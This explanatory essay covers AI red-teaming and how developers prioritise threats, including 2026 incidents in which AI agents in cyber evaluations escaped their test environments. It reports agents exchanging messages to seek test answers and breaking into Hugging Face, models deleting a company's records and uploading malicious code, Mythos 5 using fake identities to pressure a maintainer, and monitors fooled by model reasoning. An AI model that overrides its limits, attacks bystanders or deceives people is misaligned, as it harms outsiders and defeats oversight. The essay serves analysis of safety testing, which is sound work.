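Nuclear weapons require the strictest version of this approach, because a company can't judge whether an answer reveals a secret it isn't allowed to know. In April 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment. The NNSA later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

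After a year of tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list so that Anthropic's staff could read it without learning the underlying secrets. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier. The company also needed to protect its users' conversations, so the two sides tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts. It caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

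These figures imply that roughly three quarters of the prompts were concerning, since every mistake was a concerning prompt that the classifier missed. There may have been only about a hundred harmless prompts, and a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would have a better than one-in-three chance of making no mistakes on a hundred of them. In real use, the classifier did raise some false alarms when news from the Middle East led more people to discuss nuclear weapons. Anthropic found that it could clear these up by reviewing flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught some of the company's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

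The public therefore learned quite a lot about the protection but almost nothing about the danger. Firstpost noted during the tests that Anthropic had disclosed no findings. This secrecy seems reasonable for nuclear weapons, because the most important facts were secret long before AI and the NNSA doesn't profit from sales of Claude. Anthropic also promised to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The case for this much secrecy is weaker in biology and cybersecurity, where more of the knowledge is public and many outside scientists could check a developer's work.

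The American government is extending secret testing to hacking abilities. The National Security Agency (NSA) has a key role in the voluntary scheme, but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Lawmakers have criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*).

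The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers, should assess the standard. This would keep the tests secret while giving the public an independent assessment of the standard.

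Auditors can also run their own tests. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had failed to stop its investigators from developing detailed plans for terrorist attacks (Dille, 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*). People don't need to read the plans to learn from this that the safeguards failed. But these products were already on the market. To give the same warning before a release, an auditor still needs the developer's permission to test the model.

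## Who can be harmed by the testing itself?

Red-teaming can harm the people who do it, because they spend their days producing and reading material that most people would avoid. It can also harm outsiders. In 2026, AI models taking hacking tests broke into the systems of several real organisations that had not agreed to take part.

### Strain on testers

Pendse and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, think red-teaming creates risks to mental health that content moderators don't face. Moderators review disturbing posts and decide whether to remove them, but red-teamers have to come up with the disturbing material first. They often have to play a role, and so help to write what distresses them. When they get a model to produce something harmful, they must record it, judge how much damage it could do, and then start again.

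Nobody knows how common such problems are. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little research on the psychological effects of red-teaming, so most of the evidence comes from moderators. For *I've Seen Enough* (2025), trained assessors carried out diagnostic interviews with moderators in the US, contractors in other countries, and a comparison group who worked in technical support and data labelling. The moderators had high rates of mental health problems, even compared with those in studies of healthcare workers and of the early COVID-19 pandemic. This doesn't prove that moderation caused the problems, but the study recommends extending protections for moderators to red-teamers.

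The risk probably varies a great deal between red-teamers. A virologist checking a model's laboratory advice mostly reads technical text, while someone testing for violent or sexual material does work much closer to a content moderator's.

Testers' pay and support vary too. Many red-teamers, like many moderators, are not full-time employees of the company whose model they test, so they may have no benefits that cover mental healthcare. In 2023, Time magazine reported that Kenyan contract workers took home less than $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and abuse to help OpenAI build a safety filter. These workers were not attacking a model, but a company could easily hire red-teamers in the same way.

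Employers can warn testers about what they will see, let them choose or decline topics, encourage breaks and keep track of their mood. These measures are fairly cheap, but a contractor paid by the task loses money by taking a break, and may worry that declining a topic will mean less work next month. Automated attackers can spare people from writing some of the worst requests, although somebody may still have to read the answers.

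### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and they ran as agents, which work through many steps with little human direction. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had left off the classifiers that protect its public products (OpenAI, 2026).

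The agents were supposed to work separately, without direct internet access, but they got online, exchanged messages and looked for the answers to the test. They identified Hugging Face as a possible source. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to a legal complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

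Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company apologised to users for any disruption and recommended that they replace their access tokens and check their accounts for suspicious activity. The agents also broke into an application run by a customer of Modal, another cloud company, and used four accounts on other services. OpenAI said the incident had not affected its own customers' data.

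OpenAI had missed earlier signs of trouble. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May one of its teams saw an agent posting messages and using the internet without permission. In early July, the agents caused an outage, and the security team fixed some of the weaknesses the agents had used. But the leaders of that response didn't know that the agents were communicating, and OpenAI restarted the tests. Within days the agents had broken into Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests four days later.

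The attack did not improve the agents' scores. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the test would also check how they had found it, so they kept going. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and concluded that, without proper safeguards, capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody directed.

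### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. It found three, which it described on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and it disclosed a fourth on 9 September.

All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside partner. Anthropic had switched off the classifiers and monitoring that protect its public models, though the models being tested still had their safety training. Anthropic told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open.

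Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public software library, and 15 outside systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model then broke into more of that company's systems. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application but stopped when it identified the company as real. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outsiders after it was unable to abandon its task.

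Anthropic contacted the organisations in the first three incidents within three days of identifying them. But the earliest of these had happened in April, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach at first had not noticed anything. Anthropic didn't find the January incident until August, so the victims went about seven months without a warning.

In July, Anthropic thought the main problem was operational. It largely believed the models' statements that they were in a simulation. In September, it decided that the models had also been misaligned, because they pursued their tasks recklessly and tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic admitted that it should not have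 relied so heavily on what the models said they believed.

That correction matters to anyone who might be the next accidental target. Closing the open connection would not be enough, because a model that will attack real systems on weak excuses is still dangerous the next time somebody makes a mistake.

### The UK institute's test

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident while comparing two simulated computer networks it uses to test hacking ability. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would.

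In 10 of the runs, agents took action against real people or organisations. This happened in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused.

AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and the institute stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It later informed GitHub, the site that hosted the project, and the other people affected. It found no evidence of real-world harm. That finding seems slightly too generous, since the maintainer had to fend off a determined attempt at deception. AISI acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented something worse.

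The institute blamed some of its own choices. It had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need the instruction. Some runs also contained a mistake that made the task look impossible without breaking the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

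A follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), replayed the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less marked behaviour.

### Why the tests reached outsiders

Suppose the school wants to know whether its AI tutor could steal an exam paper. It builds a fake exam board on a computer it believes is offline, turns off the tutor's safeguards and tells it to get the paper. If the computer is actually online, the tutor may break into the real exam board. Nobody there agreed to the test, and they may not know the school has an AI tutor.

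The companies and AISI had switched off safeguards and told the models to attack something, so outsiders' safety depended mostly on keeping the models away from real systems. OpenAI's barriers failed, Anthropic and its partner didn't check that theirs were in place, and AISI had chosen to allow internet access.

The design of the tests made this more dangerous. Hacking exercises reward a model for persisting when the obvious routes fail, and a model whose task is broken or impossible may look for a solution somewhere it shouldn't. Developers also run these exercises so often that rare failures will eventually happen. Anthropic's first three incidents came from six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If every run carried that risk, a developer that did a trial of 1,000 runs would have about a 96% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

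Testers had also been thinking mainly about what users might do with a model after its release. But the model itself could do real damage as soon as it got out of the test environment. Anthropic acknowledged that an exercise can look low-risk when all the companies in it are fictional.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The state accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights the public shares. It alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its tests properly and misled the public about safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

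OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It also said the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The incidents at Anthropic and AISI lend some support to that objection. But they don't rebut the allegation that OpenAI carried on despite warnings, which its own account of May and early July partly supports. A court has yet to decide whether OpenAI's conduct broke the law.

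The lawsuit also criticises OpenAI for deliberately removing safeguards when testing its models. This is the state's weakest point, because testers must remove safeguards to measure a model's full abilities, and AISI does so too. A ruling that the practice is unlawful in itself could prevent useful tests. The state has a better case when it argues that OpenAI ran such tests in an environment it had reason to think was insecure.

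California is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $400,000, though it could count violations differently. Court orders about how OpenAI runs its tests would probably matter more. The state also wants restitution, which Xinhua describes as the return of money or property that OpenAI improperly obtained. Restitution may do little for Hugging Face, whose main loss was presumably the cost of dealing with the attack.

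### Legal limits on testers

Some tests are illegal even if they harm no bystander. In the UK, it is a crime to make an indecent image of a child, including a realistic computer-generated one, so a tester who asks an image model for such a picture could commit a serious offence if the model produces it. Developers have an obvious duty to make sure their models can't create these images, but they can't lawfully check by trying to generate them.

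To get round this, the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill in November 2025 that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can produce this material. The government also planned to ask experts to design safeguards to keep illegal images from leaking and protect the testers' wellbeing. Authorisation seems better than a general exemption for researchers, which anyone caught with such images might try to use as a defence.

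Outside researchers who test a released model without the company's permission risk having their accounts suspended for breaking its terms of use, or being threatened with a lawsuit. Longpre and colleagues, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), proposed that companies promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers who follow rules on disclosing flaws, or close their accounts for this work. Companies could still act against people who only pretend to be researchers.

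Computer-security researchers already have some protection from prosecution. In 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. The policy covers research designed to avoid harm to individuals and the public, but it doesn't stop a company from suing. It also concerns security flaws, so it may not protect someone who tests whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice.

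AI researchers need similar protection, because without it companies have too much power over who can check their claims. But a company can waive only its own complaints against a researcher. It can't permit the researcher to expose somebody else's computers or data to an attack.

### Would it be worse not to test?

Developers can reply that skipping these tests would put far more people at risk, since criminals might then be the first to discover what a model can do, and they would act on what they found. AISI similarly said that its job was to find such behaviour before more capable models are widely deployed.

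This is a good reason to test, but it doesn't justify leaving bystanders exposed. AISI could have let its agents download tools without letting them contact strangers, and Anthropic would have lost nothing by checking that its partner's exercises were offline. Researchers also learned a lot from the incidents by recreating them in simulation. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because models may behave differently when the targets are real, but the simulations still gave it a useful comparison without involving anyone else's computers.

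A sealed network is less realistic than the internet, so testers may underestimate what a model could do for a real attacker. Isolation can also fail. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents won't escape their test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent escapes.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the rules Anthropic now asks every organisation to follow when testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Tests should run offline by default, and testers should confirm this each time. They should check that every task has a solution and tell the model plainly what it may not touch. Before the real test begins, they should have the model try to escape under close supervision to find weaknesses in the barriers.

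AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. By 1 October it had tightened its internet access controls and added live monitoring, and was ready to resume most of its work, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Open internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

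Live monitoring is important because a review the next day comes too late to protect the victim. The monitor also has to judge the model's actions without relying on the model's explanation of them. When Anthropic tried one set of monitors on the records of its incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 attack because they relied on the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

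Testers should tell victims as soon as they have good reason to think a model has reached their systems, even if they don't yet understand how. Hugging Face could have begun defending itself earlier if OpenAI had recognised what its agents were doing. Regular searches of old records would also help, because an organisation won't know to change its passwords until someone notices the break-in.

Compensation has received less attention. After the attack, OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access to its models for cyber defence, and Anthropic worked with affected organisations to repair the damage. That help is useful, but the company that caused the harm still decides what it owes. European law requires drug trial sponsors to have arrangements for compensating injured participants. Bystanders to an AI test have at least as strong a claim, because trial participants know the risks and have agreed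 to take them. Developers could promise in advance to pay for investigations, repairs and lost working time, and buy insurance to cover the cost. Insurers would then have a financial reason to check whether the test computers were offline.

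## How do developers decide which threats come first?

Every test takes expert time and money, and some tests put outsiders at risk, so developers can't look equally hard for every kind of misuse. Suppose a company has 1,000 hours of expert time before a release and 20 threats to test. If it divides the time equally, each threat gets 50 hours, less than a third of what Anthropic and its experts spent on biology in 2023. If a flaw turns up on average once in 100 hours of testing, testers would then have about a 61% chance of missing it. If the company instead gives five threats 200 hours each, that chance falls to about 14%, but the company learns nothing about the other 15.

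Most leading developers publish a framework that names the dangers they put first, and they usually promise stronger protections only for those dangers.

### OpenAI's five criteria

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI gives its closest attention to "tracked categories" of threat. To be tracked, a threat must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. These five criteria are based partly on Meta's framework. OpenAI doesn't list the threats that fail them.

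A threat is plausible if somebody can describe how a frontier model would lead to severe harm. A person could ask a model how to set off a volcano, but nobody has described how the answer could cause an eruption.

A threat is measurable if developers can test for abilities that closely track the danger. A model might help an authoritarian government stay in power by wearing down its opponents over many years. That could be terrible, but it is hard to think of a pre-release test that would show how much the model would contribute.

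OpenAI calls a harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, a threshold far above the harm done by pupils cheating with an AI tutor.

A threat is net new if nobody could bring it about with the tools available in 2021. An army using a model to plan a bombardment that kills thousands would not qualify, because armies could already do that. An old kind of harm can still qualify if a model lets new attackers cause it or makes it much cheaper. For this reason, OpenAI tracks whether models could help attackers with biological weapons that already exist.

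The last criterion is that the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. A propaganda campaign that persuaded parents not to vaccinate their children could eventually kill thousands, but health authorities would have years to notice and respond.

Four of these criteria describe the threat, but measurability depends on how well researchers can test for it. Developers can therefore leave a danger off the list because researchers don't yet know how to study it, even if it is worse than the dangers listed.

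### Tracked and research categories

OpenAI has three tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning models that speed up AI research. It measures these abilities for each release the framework covers. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, approves the threat models.

OpenAI puts dangers that don't yet meet the criteria into five "research categories", for which it develops threat models and better tests. One covers nuclear and radiological weapons. The others mostly concern what a model might do by itself, such as copying itself to other computers or underperforming on tests. Some of these abilities would do no direct harm but could defeat the safeguards against other dangers.

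A threat's priority depends partly on how easily developers can measure the risk, as nuclear weapons show. A nuclear weapon could kill far more people than most chemical attacks, yet OpenAI tracks chemical weapons and only researches nuclear ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that fully studying nuclear weapons development requires access to classified information, and that an attacker would need fissile material and specialised equipment, which a model can't supply. The second reason is better because it concerns the size of the risk, not just the difficulty of testing for it.

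Within its tracked category of biological and chemical threats, OpenAI prioritises biological tests because biological weapons could do more harm. It also uses the biological results to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold for the whole category. This saves effort, but a model that is unusually good at chemistry and only average at biology might get too little attention.

OpenAI may soon change its criteria. On 18 August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, it said it would "evolve" the framework because it needed a broader approach. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described this as a rewrite of a document that dates mostly from December 2023. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still using the existing framework to rate its Astra model. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its protections during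 research, internal use and public release. But it does not appear to have published a new edition of the framework by early December, so the April 2025 criteria probably still apply.

### How the frameworks compare

Developers largely agree on which threats come first. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve developers as they stood in December 2025. Eleven list biological weapons or a broader category that includes them, ten list cyberattacks, and six list AI systems that automate AI research. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA list persuasion or manipulation.

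The largest developers still differ in important ways. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July sets four thresholds. One covers helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Another covers new weapons of this kind that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The other two cover AI systems that sabotage the people relying on them and AI systems that automate research.

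Anthropic's table of thresholds has no entry for cyberattacks, although METR listed cyber operations among the threats that an earlier version covered. Anthropic still tests its models for hacking and blocks risky requests. It may have left cyberattacks out because the policy is about the worst outcomes, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems".

Google published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026, and it was still the newest edition in late September, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. Google sets "critical capability levels" for abilities that could lead to severe harm. The new edition adds "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. (Google's tracked levels are lower than its critical ones, whereas OpenAI's tracked categories are its highest priority.)

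| Threat | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked category | Separate thresholds for known and new weapons | Critical and tracked levels |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category | No threshold | Covered by the same levels as biological and chemical weapons |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked category | No threshold | Critical level |
| Manipulation | Outside the Preparedness Framework | No threshold | Critical level, still exploratory |
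| Automated AI research | Tracked category | Threshold | Two critical levels |
| Models that evade human control | Research categories | Threshold | Tracked level |

Companies use different baselines to decide what counts as new. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, while Google compares it with a world without generative AI. For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best models of 2023. Some models could already explain a good deal of science by then, so a new model could seem to add less by Anthropic's baseline than by Google's.

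Not all the companies require a threat to be measurable. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it relies on developers making a strong argument that their models are safe. This lets it include dangers that OpenAI's criteria might exclude. But Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument.

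### Comparing a rare attack with a common fraud

A made-up example shows how hard it is to rank threats even with numbers. Suppose an attack has a 0.1% chance of happening in any year and would harm a million people. A common type of fraud has 10,000 victims a year. Testers think a new model would make the attack a tenth likelier and the fraud 5% commoner. The expected number of extra victims each year is:

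attack: 0.001 × 0.10 × 1,000,000 = 100

fraud: 10,000 × 0.05 = 500

By expected victims, the fraud deserves attention first only if the attack's starting chance is below 0.5%. If that chance is 1%, the model adds 1,000 expected victims of the attack, which then comes first. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented attack that precisely, and well-informed experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten.

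Using a middle estimate doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the developer thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. Its middle guess might be 0.1%, which is ten times the low figure and a tenth of the high one. But the average of the two is 0.505%, which gives 505 extra victims and puts the attack narrowly ahead. Almost all of that average comes from the high estimate. Uncertainty can therefore be a reason to take a rare catastrophe more seriously, but it also lets one pessimistic expert change the ranking. If a developer publishes only its final ranking, readers can't see how much it depends on such a guess.

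Counting victims also ignores how badly each one is harmed. A bank may refund someone who loses money to fraud, while a victim of the attack may die. With the original figures, anyone who thinks the attack harms each victim more than five times as badly as fraud does should put the attack first.

A catastrophe may deserve even more weight than that, because a million casualties at once could overwhelm hospitals that would cope with the same number spread over decades, and society might not recover well enough to learn from its mistakes. But a developer that can choose any weight can justify any ranking, including one that puts the attack, which will probably never happen, above the fraud, which will certainly have victims this year. Developers should at least say how much extra weight they give to catastrophes.

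OpenAI's definition of severe harm works more like a cut-off. If the fraud takes $1,000 from each of 10,000 people, the total loss is $10 million, a ten-thousandth of $100 billion. That is far below the cut-off, even though, on the original figures, the model adds five times as many fraud victims as attack victims. OpenAI says it set the cut-off high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size.

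The order also depends on what testing can achieve. Suppose a month of red-teaming would lead to safeguards that remove 80% of the added risk from the attack but only 10% from the fraud, because a fraudulent email can look much like an honest one. Spending the month on the attack would prevent 80 expected victims, compared with 50 for the fraud, so testers should start with the attack even though the fraud is the bigger problem.

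### How priorities have changed

In 2023, developers were most worried about biology. By 2025, OpenAI reported that unprotected versions of models like its research agent, deep research, were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Anthropic turned on its stronger protections in May 2025.

Cybersecurity became a higher priority later. In its April 2025 framework update, OpenAI said that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, the lower of its two danger levels. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that its model Astra had reached the higher level, Critical. It confirmed the rating on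 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

The tests that led to this rating show why cyber findings can change priorities quickly. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than the company's previous model and found and used two zero-days. Testers can find out on a computer within minutes whether an exploit works. A comparable check in biology can take weeks in a laboratory, and testers can't ethically carry out the most dangerous steps.

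Biology probably came first partly because its worst outcomes are severe, and partly because early chatbots were better at explaining things than doing them. Hacking a company takes a long sequence of actions, and models only became good at that later. The higher priority now given to cybersecurity doesn't mean that biology has become safer. Google, for example, assessed its newest model against both its critical and its tracked levels for CBRN weapons (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026).

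Developers have also begun to pay more attention to what models do without a malicious user. When OpenAI prepared Astra for release, it planned for severe cyber harm both from criminals using the model and from the model taking unauthorised actions itself. The Hugging Face attack had made the second risk a clear concern.

### What records of misuse can add

Red-teamers have to guess how people will use a model, and records of real use can show where they guessed wrong. A developer that learns of unexpected misuse should change what it tests, even if other threats seemed more serious in advance.

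Claude did most of the work in the state-sponsored hacking operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, although Anthropic had reported in March that its models still lagged behind expert hackers. Newer models explain some of the difference. But the case also showed that a model doesn't have to match the best human hackers to be valuable to an attacker, especially an attacker that can build its own tools.

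The operation probably would not have met OpenAI's definition of severe, so it doesn't contradict the company's April 2025 claim that its models couldn't yet pose severe risks. But it shows how much harm can happen without meeting that definition.

The Hugging Face attack exposed a mistake in how OpenAI had set its priorities. The company had concentrated its monitoring on what it thought most dangerous, the internal use of frontier models and its largest training runs. Constantin reported that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, which helps explain why the company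 had been selective before.

Records of misuse also have limits. A company sees only the misuse it detects, and it usually can't see what people do with models they have downloaded. A log may show that a criminal used a model but not whether it helped. Records measure common harms much better than rare ones. Good statistics would probably show the fraud in the earlier example rising from 10,000 victims to 10,500, but investigators would still have to work out whether AI caused the increase.

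A clean record is very weak evidence about how likely the attack is. The chance of seeing no attack in ten years is about 99% if the annual chance is 0.1%, and still about 90% if the annual chance is 1%. Ten quiet years would hardly help a developer decide between the two figures, even though its ranking of threats depends on which is right. OpenAI similarly says that new risks may need significant safeguards even if the harm has never happened. Developers should use records to rank everyday threats and to test their assumptions about attackers, but they have to rank catastrophic threats without waiting for such records.

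### Why did OpenAI drop persuasion?

The best-known dispute about priorities concerns persuasion. OpenAI used to test how well its models could change people's minds. It stopped in April 2025, although its recent models had already reached "medium" risk in this area, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

OpenAI didn't need to drop persuasion to avoid blocked releases, because the same update let it release a "high risk" model in any category if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. The timing looks suspicious because OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model with more than a medium risk, as Fortune reported, so a small further increase in persuasive ability could have blocked a release under the old rule. Dropping persuasion did spare the company from having to show that its safeguards against it were good enough.

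OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three: the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave; limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying; and investigations into influence operations, which are organised attempts to manipulate public opinion.

Harmful manipulation returned in May 2026 as one of four kinds of systemic risk listed in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal obligations. But OpenAI has set no detailed risk levels for it and calls its approach "exploratory". The company argues that many of these risks are better addressed by monitoring after release than by testing beforehand.

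This is a reasonable argument about influence operations. A persuasive paragraph written for a propagandist may be no different from one written for an honest campaign. The damage depends on who spreads it, how many fake accounts they have and whether anyone believes it. A tester who sees only the model can't observe any of that, but monitoring can reveal accounts working together.

But OpenAI can monitor only the models it runs. Four months after it dropped the persuasion tests, it published the weights of its gpt-oss models, so testing those models before release was its last chance to learn about the danger in time. Monitoring also works poorly when the harm happens in private, as when a model gradually persuades one lonely person to hand over their savings.

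Google's choice suggests that developers can keep manipulation on their list of threats while they learn how to measure it. Google's critical level for manipulation covers models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in important situations. Google labels this level exploratory, but recommends the same security for models that reach it as for models that reach its weapons and cyber levels. OpenAI could have made persuasion a research category, which would have committed it to developing better tests. Its decision to leave persuasion out entirely is hard to justify by measurement problems alone.

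### Everyday harms

Critics complain more broadly that catastrophic threats crowd out everyday harms. METR's comparison of twelve developers gives them some support. None of the developers lists fraud among its threats, only Cohere lists child sexual exploitation, and only Cohere and NVIDIA list discrimination. Classmates who use an image model to make fake nude pictures of a woman do her serious harm, but separate cases like hers, however many there are, don't fit the usual picture of a catastrophe.

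The developers reply that these frameworks were not meant to cover every risk. Anthropic says it handles other concerns through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. Google leaves other risks to its AI Principles, and OpenAI says its wider safety measures address many harms below its framework's threshold. Companies also have more chances to learn from everyday harms after release, because each case is smaller and there are many of them.

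This is a good answer to the charge that companies ignore everyday harms, but it doesn't show that they give those harms enough attention. A company has usually promised in advance to act if it finds a dangerous biological ability, but the frameworks generally require no specific response if it finds that a model is very good at writing fraudulent messages. Staff who work on preventing fraud may therefore find it harder to get money or to delay a release.

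The law could narrow this gap. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. This threshold is far lower than the one in its Preparedness Framework, but it still excludes fraud that takes small amounts from many people in separate incidents. Google's tracked levels also include risks short of catastrophe, but so far there are only two, one for CBRN weapons and one for a model's ability to act stealthily and understand its own situation. Neither covers fraud or sexual imagery.

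Ease of measurement can distort priorities among catastrophic risks too. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers any field where rapid progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics and weapons development. For now, it tests only AI research. Anthropic says that AI systems are probably strongest in this field, that progress there could speed up all the other threats, and that it is easier to assess. The first two are good reasons to start with AI research. The third is a practical excuse, though Anthropic is open about it. Testing only AI research means that a model could become very good at designing conventional weapons before these tests detected it.

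### Who checks the ranking?

A developer's own staff mostly decide which threats come first, and how the company organises them can affect the result. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), nobody disputes that different senior people are responsible for different subjects. OpenAI said its leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

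Specialists are likely to understand their own subject better than a general team would. But a biologist and a hacker may each think their own threat is the most urgent, so somebody has to compare them, and Jain is in a position to do that. Threats without a leader, such as persuasion, may have nobody to argue for making them a priority.

Outside reviews of the frameworks have been mixed. METR found that three of the twelve policies had no capability thresholds, so testers at those companies could discover a dangerous ability and have no agreed level at which it would matter. Five had no commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, and a company can't rank threats well if its tests underestimate some of them.

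*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, welcomes the tracked levels but criticises Google for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, has a similar concern about Anthropic. Its analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, finds the company's new public risk reports valuable but notes that they still depend largely on what Anthropic says about itself. GovAI also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's changes as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

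Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report must state the criteria used to choose which catastrophic risks to assess. In the first, published in February 2026, Anthropic said it had focused on a small number of "particularly salient" risks. About once a year, the company also pays a third party to check whether it followed its own procedures.

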